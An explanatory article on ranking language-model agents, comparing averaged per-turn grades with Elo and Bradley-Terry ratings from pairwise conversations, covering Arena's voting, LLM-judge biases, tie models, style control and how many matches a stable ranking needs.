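# Elo ranking of language model agents from head-to-head conversations, compared with per-turn scores

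## Two ways to score a conversation

A language model agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks through conversation, such as booking a table or changing a flight, often with the help of tools or a database. People who build or buy these agents mostly compare them in one of two ways. They can grade each reply, typically on a scale of 1 to 5, and average the grades into a per-turn score. A turn is one message from the user and the agent's reply to it. Or they can show a judge whole conversations by different agents side by side, ask which is better, and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

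Elo ranking and per-turn scoring sometimes put the same agents in a different order. The difference depends largely on how each method treats a mistake that the agent later corrects. There is no agreement on whether an agent that makes a mistake and recovers should rank above one whose every reply is sound.

### A table for four

Suppose that in turn one a customer asks for a table for four on Friday at seven, and the agent asks for her name. She gives it in turn two, and the agent confirms a table for Thursday at seven. She doesn't notice the mistake. In turn three she asks about parking and gets a correct answer. In turn four she asks for a confirmation by email. The agent checks the booking first, finds the wrong day, tells her, moves the table to Friday and sends the email.

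A per-turn grader scores each of these replies separately. Say the scores are 5, 1, 5 and 5, an average of 4. The 1 is fair, because at that point the agent had told the customer something false and nothing in the dialogue promised a correction. An agent that makes no mistakes and earns a 4 for each reply also averages 4. So might an agent that makes the Thursday mistake and never corrects it. Its polite note that the email is on its way may well earn a 5, since that is a good response to a request for an email, even though four people will arrive on Friday to find no table.

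A judge who reads the whole dialogue can easily rank the careless agent last. The other two are harder to rank because both customers got their table. But one customer had a false confirmation for two turns, and she would have had no table if she had left after the parking question. One judge will mark the agent down for the false confirmation, and another will credit it for checking its own work.

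Some tests score whole dialogues without a judge. In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks for agents, a program checks the outcome. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the task called for. Under this rule, the corrected booking passes and counts the same as the clean one, provided the move from Thursday leaves no trace in the records.

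### Four combinations

A judge can read a single reply or the entire dialogue, and can grade one agent alone or pick the better of two. These choices are independent, so there are four combinations. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried all four with paid raters in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*.

| | One agent, graded alone | Two agents, compared |
|---|---|---|
| **One turn at a time** | A grade for each reply, then an average | At every turn, a choice between two replies to the same message |
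| **The whole dialogue** | One grade when the conversation is over | A choice between two finished conversations |

In Smith and colleagues' single-agent set-up, a rater chatted with one bot until each side had sent six messages. The rater marked each reply as it came, such as for whether it was engaging, and at the end graded the whole conversation from 1 to 5. To compare whole dialogues, raters read two finished conversations and chose between the two bots, a method from *ACUTE-EVAL* by Li, Weston and Roller (2019). *ACUTE-EVAL* showed the bots' lines in colour and the human partners' lines in grey, so that a dull human would not count against the bot.

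In the remaining set-up, which is pairwise and per-turn, the rater saw two possible replies after each message, one from each bot, and picked one. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and both bots continued from there. If the rater rejects the booking agent's mistaken "Thursday" in turn two, the mistake disappears from the dialogue and the agent never gets the chance to correct it. The design therefore records errors well enough but gives agents little chance to recover from them.

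Averaged per-turn scores grade one agent, one turn at a time, while Elo ratings from head-to-head conversations compare two agents over the full dialogue. The methods therefore differ both in how much of the conversation is judged at once and in whether agents are compared. When their rankings disagree, either difference may be the cause, or both. Telling them apart requires an experiment that also compares agents on single turns and scores individual agents on whole conversations.

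### Who does the judging

The judge may be the user who had the conversation or a paid rater, who may have taken part or only read the transcript. Increasingly, it is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade a reply or pick the better of two. An LLM judge is cheap and does not suffer from fatigue, but it has its own biases. Arena, a public website where people vote between the answers of two models, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than humans do.

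A language model can also play the user. This model, called a user simulator, follows instructions such as "you want a table for four on Friday" and talks to the agent, so an evaluator can produce thousands of dialogues overnight. One project may well use a simulator to generate the dialogues and an LLM judge to compare them, in which case the faults of both affect the results.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and varied less than the people. They gave more information up front and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. The models examined also often rated the agent more favourably afterwards than people did. The reduced pushback matters most for recovery from mistakes, because many corrections in real service calls start with an annoyed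 customer, and a simulator is less likely to prod an agent into finding its mistake.

Simulated users also stray from their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scored the simulated user separately from the agent and found that the user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs. Some of the agents in those runs may have deserved to pass, but the test they took differed slightly from the one specified.

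### Why raters compare

A pair of grades, such as a 4 and a 2, seems to give more information than a preference for one agent, but raters use the scale differently, and one rater's 4 is another's 3. Smith and colleagues cite psychology research showing that people are less reliable at placing a single item on a scale than at telling two items apart. Raters also judge agents against whatever they saw first, so a mediocre agent looks good after a terrible one. Grades also shift as the pool of raters changes, even when the agents stay the same. Li and colleagues therefore argued that researchers cannot compare grades across papers and have to regrade the old agents whenever a new one comes along.

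The problem is worse on an open website, where nobody trains the raters. In *Chatbot Arena*, which described Arena under its original name, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained that they chose pairwise comparison because it is difficult to hold so many users to one grading rubric, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

LLM judges' grades also bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), several models graded pairs of responses in which one was the known favourite. The favourites often scored above 8 out of 10, and two of the judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. When judges graded the same response repeatedly, at least one grade in five differed from the judge's most frequent grade for that response.

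Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared the two methods using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 graded single replies from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and on 7,000 pairs of replies it gave both the same grade 59.8 per cent of the time. When prompted to compare the two replies directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9 per cent of cases, and its agreement with the reference labels, on pairs where it did choose, rose from 75.2 to 81.1 per cent. Where two replies had received equal grades but differed in quality, direct comparison found the better one 78.5 per cent of the time.

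It is less clear how far this applies to ranking agents. The data were single replies rather than dialogues, and ties do the most damage when somebody has to choose between two particular replies. Landesberg acknowledges that the usual agreement figures may be good enough for ranking models over many prompts. An average over thousands of replies can separate two agents even if the judge ties them more than half the time. But averaging doesn't correct for drift. If July's raters are more generous than May's, every agent graded in July gets an advantage.

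Comparing conversations doesn't remove bias, and Landesberg cites work showing that it can amplify a judge's existing biases. The wording of the question still matters. Li and colleagues tested several phrasings on about 20 raters each, using the same pair of conversations. When asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6 per cent of raters gave the most common answer. With a longer question that asked them to suppose one speaker was interesting and the other boring, 86.7 per cent did.

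### What a comparison leaves out

Head-to-head comparisons measure only relative performance. A win shows that one agent did better than its opponent on that occasion, and an agent can win even when both booked the wrong day. Arena's early interface had a "both are bad" button, but ratings still depend on who the opponents are, so an agent that repeatedly beats poor opponents can look good.

Elo-style scores also change meaning as new models join the ranking. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, notes that 1200 today may not equal 1200 six months ago. It therefore compares every new model with the same 20 opponents on the same 70 prompts, which takes 1,400 comparisons per model and costs about $6.59 in fees for the LLM judge. This keeps scores comparable over time, at least while the judge and its settings stay the same, but those opponents may become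 too weak to tell strong new models apart.

Arena fixes the score of only one model. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, sets an older model, Mixtral, at 1114 and scores all the others relative to it. This keeps the whole scale from shifting up or down, but the voters and the prompts they write can still change.

### How Arena collects its votes

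Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. In its main format, Battle Mode, a user types any message, two models with hidden names answer side by side, and the user votes for one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the public ranking, and the site computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Elo.

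In the 2024 design, a user who could not decide after one answer could keep chatting with the same two models until they preferred one, so the vote still compared two dialogues, however short. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, explains that the site draws new models for the next response once the user has voted. According to LMArena, both new models get the winning reply as conversation history, while after a tie each gets the reply from its own side.

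A long chat on Arena can therefore be a series of separate votes on different pairs of models. In the restaurant booking example, with a vote at every turn, the agent that said "Thursday" would drop out if it lost the vote in turn two. If it won because the customer missed the mistake, two other models would continue from the wrong booking, and one of them would get the credit for correcting it.

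Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from ordinary one-to-one chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site turns 10 per cent of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles begin partway through a conversation, and the users tend to bring longer and harder requests. They also introduced two new biases, one in favour of the model on the left and another in favour of models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now corrects for both. Still, users are voting on how the two models continue a conversation that a third model may have started.

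### How long a voted conversation is

Most LMArena conversations are one turn long. The average was 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues published, which ran to January 2024. In LMArena's 2025 data, about 70 per cent of votes were the first in their session, and 17.76 per cent of the prompts for those first votes were classed as multi-turn.

The newest count comes from compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs for a mainly French-speaking public. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses its July 2026 release, using only what was on screen at the time of each vote. Of 137,293 votes with a clear winner, 15,552 (11.3 per cent) came after more than one user message, so nearly nine in ten were judgements of a single reply. The exact share may not hold for Arena, because compar:IA has a different public and is used a good deal in schools, but older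 Arena figures show a similar pattern.

On the *compar:IA* site, users can give turn-level judgements by reacting to individual messages and dialogue-level judgements by voting on the whole conversation (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026). When a conversation has only one turn, the two are nearly equivalent.

Users seem to reward somewhat different things when they vote on longer conversations. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones, but users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from those who stop. Evidence from training is firmer. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that adding multi-turn conversations to a model's preference training data raised its score on a multi-turn test by up to 9.2 points and left its single-turn chat ability mostly unchanged. An arena where nearly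 everyone votes after one reply could miss almost all of such an improvement.

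## Turning wins and losses into ratings

The same formula turns votes into ratings whether each vote covers one reply or a whole dialogue. Only the verdict enters the calculation, as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually 0.5 for a tie. The judge of each match therefore decides how much a corrected mistake should count against an agent, for example when comparing a booking that the agent had to fix with one that was right the first time.

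### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist, developed the system in 1959. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, which is the probability of winning if there are no ties. For agents A and B with ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score of A is

`E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))`

Two agents with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, a voting site for image and video generators, give the example of 1200 against 1100, which works out at 0.64. A pair at 2200 and 2100 would have the same 0.64, because only the difference matters. After the match, A's rating changes to

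`R' = R + K(S − E)`

Here S is the actual score and K, the K-factor, is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An agent gains more from beating a favourite than from beating an outsider because E was lower.

Suppose two agents start at 1000 with K = 32. A wins the first two matches and B wins the third.

| Match | Ratings before (A, B) | Expected score of A | Winner | Change for A | Ratings after (A, B) |
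|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000, 1000 | 0.500 | A | +16.0 | 1016.0, 984.0 |
| 2 | 1016.0, 984.0 | 0.546 | A | +14.5 | 1030.5, 969.5 |
| 3 | 1030.5, 969.5 | 0.587 | B | −18.8 | 1011.7, 988.3 |

In the first match, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. A gains a little less from the second win because it is now the slight favourite. For the same reason, it loses more points in the third match than it gained from either win.

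The formula can also be used in reverse to turn a win rate into a rating gap. If A beats B with probability p, their ratings should differ by 400 log10(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 60 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, 75 per cent to 191 and 90 per cent to 382. A has won two of three matches, which corresponds to 120 points, but the ratings in the table are only 23.5 points apart, about a fifth of that gap.

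### The same results in another order

If B's win comes first instead, A falls to 984, climbs to 1001.5 and finishes at 1017.3. The record is still two wins to one, but the gap is 34.7 points instead of 23.5. The gap is wider because the agents are level when B wins, so A loses 16 points instead of 18.8, and because A then gains more for beating a higher-rated opponent.

In chess it makes sense for recent games to count for more, because players improve and decline. An agent that runs on the same model with the same instructions does not improve or decline, so the order of its matches carries no information. Jiang and colleagues add that a chess player usually plays fewer than a hundred games a year, whereas an arena for AI models collects thousands of votes of uneven quality.

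*Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested how the order of results affects Elo ratings by reshuffling 1,000 results between two language models. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that some models changed rank when K went from 3 to 5. Averaging over many shuffled orders helped, but a few ranks remained unstable.

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, measured the effect of match order on a larger set. They had LLM judges compare jokes by nine models in 10,800 matches, then replayed the same verdicts in ten random orders with K = 32. A model's final rating varied between replays with a standard deviation of 29.5 points on average and 37.5 at worst. Ajayi and Mitra consider this small beside the spread of more than 200 points between models, which is fair for the top and bottom of their table but not for the middle. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, a method that ignores order put Claude 3.5 Haiku about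 4 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the average of the ten Elo replays of the same verdicts put Gemini 6 points ahead.

### Why more matches do not help

One might expect the fluctuation to fade as matches accumulate. It doesn't, and a short calculation shows why.

Take two equally good agents and call the gap between their ratings D. Each match changes D by 2K(S − E), because both ratings move. The agents are equal, so S is 1 or 0 with even odds, and chance alone pushes D up or down by K. Meanwhile the expected score pulls D back towards zero. For small gaps E is close to 0.5 + D × ln(10)/1600, so after each match

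`D' ≈ (1 − cK) × D ± K, where c = ln(10)/800 ≈ 0.0029`

The variance V of D stops changing when the noise in each match adds as much variance as the pull removes, which happens when V = (1 − cK)² × V + K². Solving for V and dropping a small term gives V ≈ K/(2c), or about 174K. The gap therefore keeps fluctuating however many matches are played, with a standard deviation of about √(174K), which is 26 points at K = 4 and 75 points at K = 32.

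A 75-point gap corresponds to a 61 per cent win rate for the higher-rated agent. At K = 32, two identical agents will be at least 75 points apart about a third of the time, and anyone who looks at the ratings then will think one agent is clearly better.

A smaller K makes the ratings steadier but slower to adjust. When two agents play only each other, half of any initial error disappears in about 7 matches at K = 32 and about 60 at K = 4.

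Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved the general result for any number of players whose skills stay fixed. Ratings end up fluctuating in a stable pattern around the true skills, and for small K the typical error shrinks in proportion to √K. (Their K is half the usual one, because they score a loss as −1.) For nine equally skilled agents at K = 32, the same reasoning gives each rating a standard deviation of about 50 points, so Ajayi and Mitra's ratings were steadier than the theory suggests.

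Averaging a rating over time removes most of the noise. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that such averages come close to the true ratings in a version of Elo that caps how high or low a rating can go. A small bias remains, and their bound on it shrinks as K does. They also point out that each Elo update is a step of stochastic gradient descent, a standard method of fitting a model to data one example at a time, with a constant step size. Elo is fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which an evaluator who has kept all the results can fit directly.

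### Fitting all the results at once

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It uses the same curve as Elo to turn a rating gap into a win probability, but gives each agent one fixed rating for the whole data set. Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

To do so, one multiplies together the probabilities of all the results, or equivalently adds up their logarithms. If Wij is the number of times agent i beat agent j, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

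`log L = sum over all i and j of Wij × log(1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400)))`

The only match data in log L are the win counts, so the order of the matches doesn't affect it. Adding 50 points to every rating also leaves log L unchanged, so the evaluator has to fix the scale, for instance by making the ratings average 1000.

Raising an agent's rating slightly increases log L if the agent has won more matches than its current rating predicts, and decreases it if the agent has won fewer. So at the maximum, every agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Jiang and colleagues find this point with logistic regression. Ajayi and Mitra use an iterative method that is simple enough to do by hand. They define each agent's strength as s = 10^(R/400) and start every strength at 1. They then repeatedly replace each strength with the agent's total wins divided by the sum, over its opponents,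 of (matches played)/(own strength + opponent's strength), until the values stop changing.

Suppose each pair of agents A, B and C plays 20 matches. A beats B 12–8, A beats C 11–9 and B beats C 16–4, so A has 23 wins, B has 24 and C has 13. All strengths start at 1, so each agent's denominator is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20, and the first round gives strengths of 1.15 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.65 for C. A then leads C by 99 points. The lead grows to 118 after the second round and settles at 121. On a scale that averages 1000, the final ratings are 1048 for B, 1036 for A and 915 for C.

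| Pair | Actual result | Result predicted by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12–8 | 9.65–10.35 |
| A against C | 11–9 | 13.35–6.65 |
| B against C | 16–4 | 13.65–6.35 |

B comes first even though it lost to A, because it has more wins overall. In a balanced round robin, where every agent meets every other equally often, ranking by fitted rating always gives the same order as ranking by wins. If B's fitted rating is above A's, then B has a higher predicted win rate than A against every other opponent, and a predicted win rate above one half against A, so its predicted total is higher. Predicted totals equal actual totals, so B also has more actual wins.

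In a balanced round robin, counting wins is therefore enough to rank the agents. The model adds a scale on which the gaps between agents are meaningful. The model is essential when agents face different opponents, as they do on Arena, because winning half the matches against strong opponents indicates a stronger agent than winning half against weak ones.

### Agents that never lose

If an agent wins every match, log L has no maximum, because raising the agent's rating always makes its perfect record more probable. The same is true for any group of agents that never loses to anyone outside the group, and an agent that never wins has the same problem in the other direction. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti note that two groups that never play each other cannot be compared. Sequential Elo gives an unbeaten agent a finite rating only because the matches stop. Cortez and Tossounian proved that when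 one player keeps beating the same opponent, the winner's rating rises without limit.

Perfect records are common in small tests. An agent that wins nine matches in ten will win all 20 matches in a test about one time in eight.

The usual remedy is to pull the ratings towards the average, which evaluators can do by adding imaginary ties to the record. After a 20–0 result, adding one tie gives a rating gap of 645 points, and adding two gives 529. The gap is then finite, but its size depends heavily on how many ties the evaluator chooses to add.

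### Ties

Elo scores a tie as half a win for each side. Chiang and colleagues did the same when they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to Arena's votes. Jiang and colleagues get the same effect by duplicating every vote and counting half of the tied votes as wins for each model.

This is simple, but it loses information. A pair of agents that tied 100 times ends up with the same ratings as a pair that won 50 matches each, even though the first two may be nearly interchangeable and the second two good at quite different things. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report that 20.4 per cent of 1,374,996 Arena votes up to September 2024 were ties.

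Statisticians worked out two alternatives decades ago, and both give ties a probability of their own. In Rao and Kupper's model from 1967, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference between the two sides falls below a threshold. In Davidson's from 1970, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

`sA : sB : v × √(sA × sB)`

where sA and sB are the strengths and v sets how common ties are. With v = 0.5, two equal agents tie 20 per cent of the time. At a gap of 191 points the share falls to 18 per cent, and at 382 points to 13.

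Ameli and colleagues found that neither model fitted Arena's votes well. With a single tie setting for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10 per cent. Letting the setting vary from pair to pair reduced the error by two orders of magnitude. Across 12 versions of the model, the top chatbots kept their places while the lower ones moved around. The rankings changed most with whether the model allowed two chatbots' performances to be correlated, and less with how it handled ties. Counting a tie as half a win is probably good enough for finding the best agent, but it is a poor choice for predicting how often two agents will tie.

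Letting an LLM judge declare a tie does not always help either. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that this option made the judge more sensitive to which answer came first and its choices less consistent with one another.

### Style control

Judges often favour long or heavily formatted answers. An evaluator who wants to separate this from quality can add a term to the rating gap:

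`gap = (Ra − Rb) + b × (La − Lb)`

La and Lb are the lengths of the two answers, and the evaluator estimates b from the votes along with the ratings. Suppose 200 extra words give an agent a 70-point advantage. An agent that wins 60 per cent of its matches while writing 200 words more than its opponent then gets the same rating as that opponent. The same approach works for the number of headings, the amount of bold text or any other measurable feature. Statisticians call such a term a covariate, and Arena calls the method style control.

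LMArena computes its rankings with *Arena-Rank*, a free software package. It fits the plain Bradley–Terry model and the version with extra terms that produces the style-controlled ranking. LMArena also reweights the data to treat models with few battles fairly, and calculates the uncertainty of each rating with a formula instead of refitting the ratings to many random samples of the votes. The package runs more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced.

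Xu and colleagues tested the length correction on a round robin of 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It raised the rank correlation with Arena from 85.4 to 96.4 per cent. However, the Arena ranking they compared against was itself style-controlled, so some of the improvement is expected because both rankings make a similar correction.

A correction for length is harder to justify for whole dialogues. An agent that notices it booked the wrong day, tells the customer and fixes the booking will use more words than one that got it right or one that never noticed its mistake. If longer dialogues tend to win, the correction would lower the first agent's rating for those extra words, even if the judges preferred it because of the recovery. Length can be a matter of style or part of the service, depending on why the dialogue was long.

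### One number per agent

All of these models, apart from the extra terms for style, describe an agent by a single rating. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, the rating gaps of 70 and 191 points add up to 261, so the models predict that A beats C 82 per cent of the time. This prediction can be checked, and the results of real agents may not match it.

In the three-agent example, the fitted ratings are off by 2.35 wins for every pair. A did better against B than the ratings predicted, as did B against C and C against A. With only 20 matches per pair, luck would produce a misfit at least this large about 6 per cent of the time even if one rating per agent were enough to describe the win probabilities.

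Ratings fail completely when the results form a full cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time, all three have the same total in a balanced round robin. Each gets a rating of 1000, and the predicted win rate is 50 per cent, which is wrong for every pair. More matches make the ratings more precise without correcting these predictions. An uneven schedule is worse because it creates a ranking where none exists. If A and B play 90 matches and the other pairs play 30 each, A is rated about 40 points above B, with C halfway between them.

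A cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose there are three equally large groups of judges, and the first ranks the agents A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. It could easily arise among people who disagree about whether accuracy, speed or a good recovery matters most in customer service.

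Xu and colleagues took four groups of three models and checked, for each instruction, whether the judge's preferences formed a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4 to 8 per cent of instructions produced a cycle, most often when the three models were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21 to 23 per cent did. Picking each winner by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance on this test. Its verdicts also depended heavily on which answer it saw first.

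When Xu and colleagues combined all the instructions, the cycles largely cancelled out. The 20 models' overall win rates contained no cycles, only milder departures from what a single rating per model implies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of its matches against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus. Under a single rating per model, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent.

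Small departures can still move agents up or down a ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, repeating this with each model as the opponent. Only 20 per cent of the models held the same position in every ranking. Noise accounts for some of this, since models of similar strength swap places easily, but the result is still a good reason to have agents play many opponents.

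*HumorRank* suggests that the choice of matches may also affect ratings. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, GPT OSS 120B was rated 1024 when all nine models met equally often, and 1138 after 3,200 matches that mostly paired models of similar standing. HumorGen-7B, a model trained to write jokes, fell from 1100 to 1023. For each model, the ranges of plausible values for the two ratings did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Ajayi and Mitra attribute the changes to volatility in the middle of the table and did not test for cycles, but we would expect ratings to depend on who played whom if a single number per model is not enough.

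Some of the inconsistency comes from the judges. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of items, such as which of two jokes was funnier or which of two cities had more people. In nearly every case the choices were too inconsistent to come from one ordering plus random noise, even after allowing for wording and the order of the options. A mixture of several orderings often predicted new choices better. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to place Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. The mixture's advantage was small or absent for jokes and city populations, and larger for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. The study did not test judgments of agents in dialogues, but if an LLM judge has several orderings, even its verdicts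 alone may contain a Condorcet paradox.

Some statistical models allow for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) estimates the whole table of win probabilities, assuming that a few underlying factors explain most of it. Such a model does not guarantee a single ranking, which is usually the reason for running the comparison.

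## How many matchups a stable ranking needs

Even when one rating per agent describes the results well, the ratings are estimated from a limited number of matches and would change slightly with a new set. The number of matches needed depends mainly on how close the agents are. It is about 95 for two agents 100 points apart and about 9,500 for two agents 10 points apart.

### Two agents

Suppose A and B play n matches without ties and A wins a share p of them. If the two are about equally good, the standard error of p, the typical distance between the observed share and A's true win probability, is about 0.5/√n. After 100 matches it is 0.05, so an even pair will often finish with a split like 55–45.

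The rating gap is 400 log10(p/(1 − p)). Its slope is 400/(ln 10 × p(1 − p)), which comes to 695 at p = 0.5, so one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points. Multiplying the standard error of p by this slope gives

`standard error of the gap ≈ 695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n`

After 100 matches, the standard error of the rating gap is 35 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of gaps that are plausible given the data, extends 1.96 standard errors, or 68 points, either side of the estimate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many matches.

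By the usual convention, a gap is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only one time in 20 when the agents are equal. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short of the threshold half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of passing it, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting D = 2.80 × 347/√n and solving for n gives

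`n ≈ (973/D)²`

An evaluator who only wants the better agent to finish ahead nine times in ten needs enough matches to make the true gap 1.28 standard errors, and that takes about a fifth as many matches.

| True gap (points) | Win rate of the better agent | Matches to detect the gap | Matches for the better agent to finish ahead nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 95 | 20 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 80 |
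| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 2,000 |

These numbers include only decisive matches, because a tie doesn't show which agent is better. If a fifth of matches end in ties, as in the Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues studied, the 380 matches in the second row become about 480. The standard error grows when the agents are far apart, reaching 579/√n at a 90 per cent win rate, but it takes few matches to detect a gap that large.

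By the same arithmetic, ordinary rankings provide little information about how judges treat corrected mistakes. Suppose two agents are identical except that one makes and corrects a mistake in a tenth of its dialogues, and judges prefer the dialogue without the mistake in 70 per cent of those cases. The other agent's overall win rate is then 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52 per cent, which takes about 4,900 matches to distinguish from 50 per cent. If the evaluator picks only tasks on which the mistake occurs, the win rate is 70 per cent and about 50 matches are enough.

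### Many agents

In a round robin of k agents with N matches each, every pair meets m = N/(k − 1) times. The direct matches between A and B estimate their gap with variance 347²/m. Every other agent C supplies a further estimate, because the gap between A and B equals the gap between A and C minus the gap between B and C. This indirect estimate has twice the variance, since it combines two measured gaps. There are k − 2 such agents. Weighting every estimate by the inverse of its variance and adding up gives a total of (m/347²) × (1 + (k − 2)/2), which simplifies to (m/347²) × k/2. Therefore

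`standard error of a gap ≈ 347 × √(2(k − 1)/(kN))`

With ten agents playing 400 matches each, 2,000 in all, the standard error of the difference between two agents' Elo ratings is 23 points. Their true ratings have to be about 65 points apart for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

To detect a 50-point gap between any two of the ten agents in a round robin, each agent must play about 680 matches, for a total of 3,400. Testing each of the 45 pairs separately, with 380 matches per pair, would take 17,100. The round robin needs a fifth as many because most of the evidence about any two agents comes from their matches against common opponents. This assumes that one rating per agent is enough to predict its results against every opponent. If A beats C more often than their ratings predict, the estimate of A's lead over B based on their matches against C will be too high.

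An evaluator who wants to rank all ten agents also has to correct for the number of comparisons. If the agents were all equal, about 2 of the 45 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 per cent level, on average. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by 45, which slightly more than doubles the number of matches required.

### Matches that share tasks, users or a judge

All these formulas assume that matches are independent, but in agent evaluations they rarely are. Most evaluations use a fixed set of tasks and rerun them to get more matches. An agent that mishandles date changes will probably lose most matches on a date-change task, and its twentieth loss there is little evidence of how it handles refunds.

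If m matches share each task, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task, the variance grows by a factor of

`1 + (m − 1)ρ`

With 50 tasks, 20 matches on each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 1,000 matches then carry as much information as 345 independent ones, and the standard error of the gap is 19 points instead of 11. Even with an unlimited number of matches on the same 50 tasks, the standard error would stay above 347 × √(0.1/50), or about 15.5 points, so reducing it further requires new tasks.

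Nobody knows ρ in advance, so evaluators estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. If a test has 50 tasks, the evaluator draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator keeps every match on the drawn tasks, refits the ratings and repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of each agent's ratings is its confidence interval. Resampling single matches would be wrong because it would treat 20 results on the same task as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

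*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer et al., 2026) ranked models that continue passages of web text, with Microsoft's Phi-4 as the judge. Each model continued the same 200 openings once and played at least 400 matches. A core group of 23 models also met each other on every opening, which gave each of them about 4,400 matches. If those matches were independent, the formula for a round robin would put the 95 per cent intervals at about ±14 points. The paper's intervals, computed by resampling the openings, were ±30 to ±39, about as wide as roughly 600 to 1,000 independent matches would give.

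The likely reason is that each continuation took part in 22 matches, so a single bad one could lose all of them. An agent with one recorded dialogue per task would have the same problem. If it books the wrong day in that dialogue and an evaluator compares it with 22 rivals, all 22 defeats come from one mistake. Running each agent several times on each task would show whether the mistake was typical.

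A formula can estimate the uncertainty in ratings without resampling. *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks LLM judges by how well they compare multi-turn conversations, uses cluster-robust intervals. These treat related results as a group when calculating uncertainty and don't require refitting the ratings 1,000 times.

Voters cause the same problem as tasks. Someone who votes 100 times on an arena brings the same tastes to every vote, and an evaluator can allow for this by resampling by voter instead of by vote. A single judge that decides every match is harder to correct for. If an LLM judge is unusually harsh on agents that admit a mistake, this affects all the matches, and resampling tasks will not reveal it. The interval then only describes how the ratings might change if the same judge saw new tasks.

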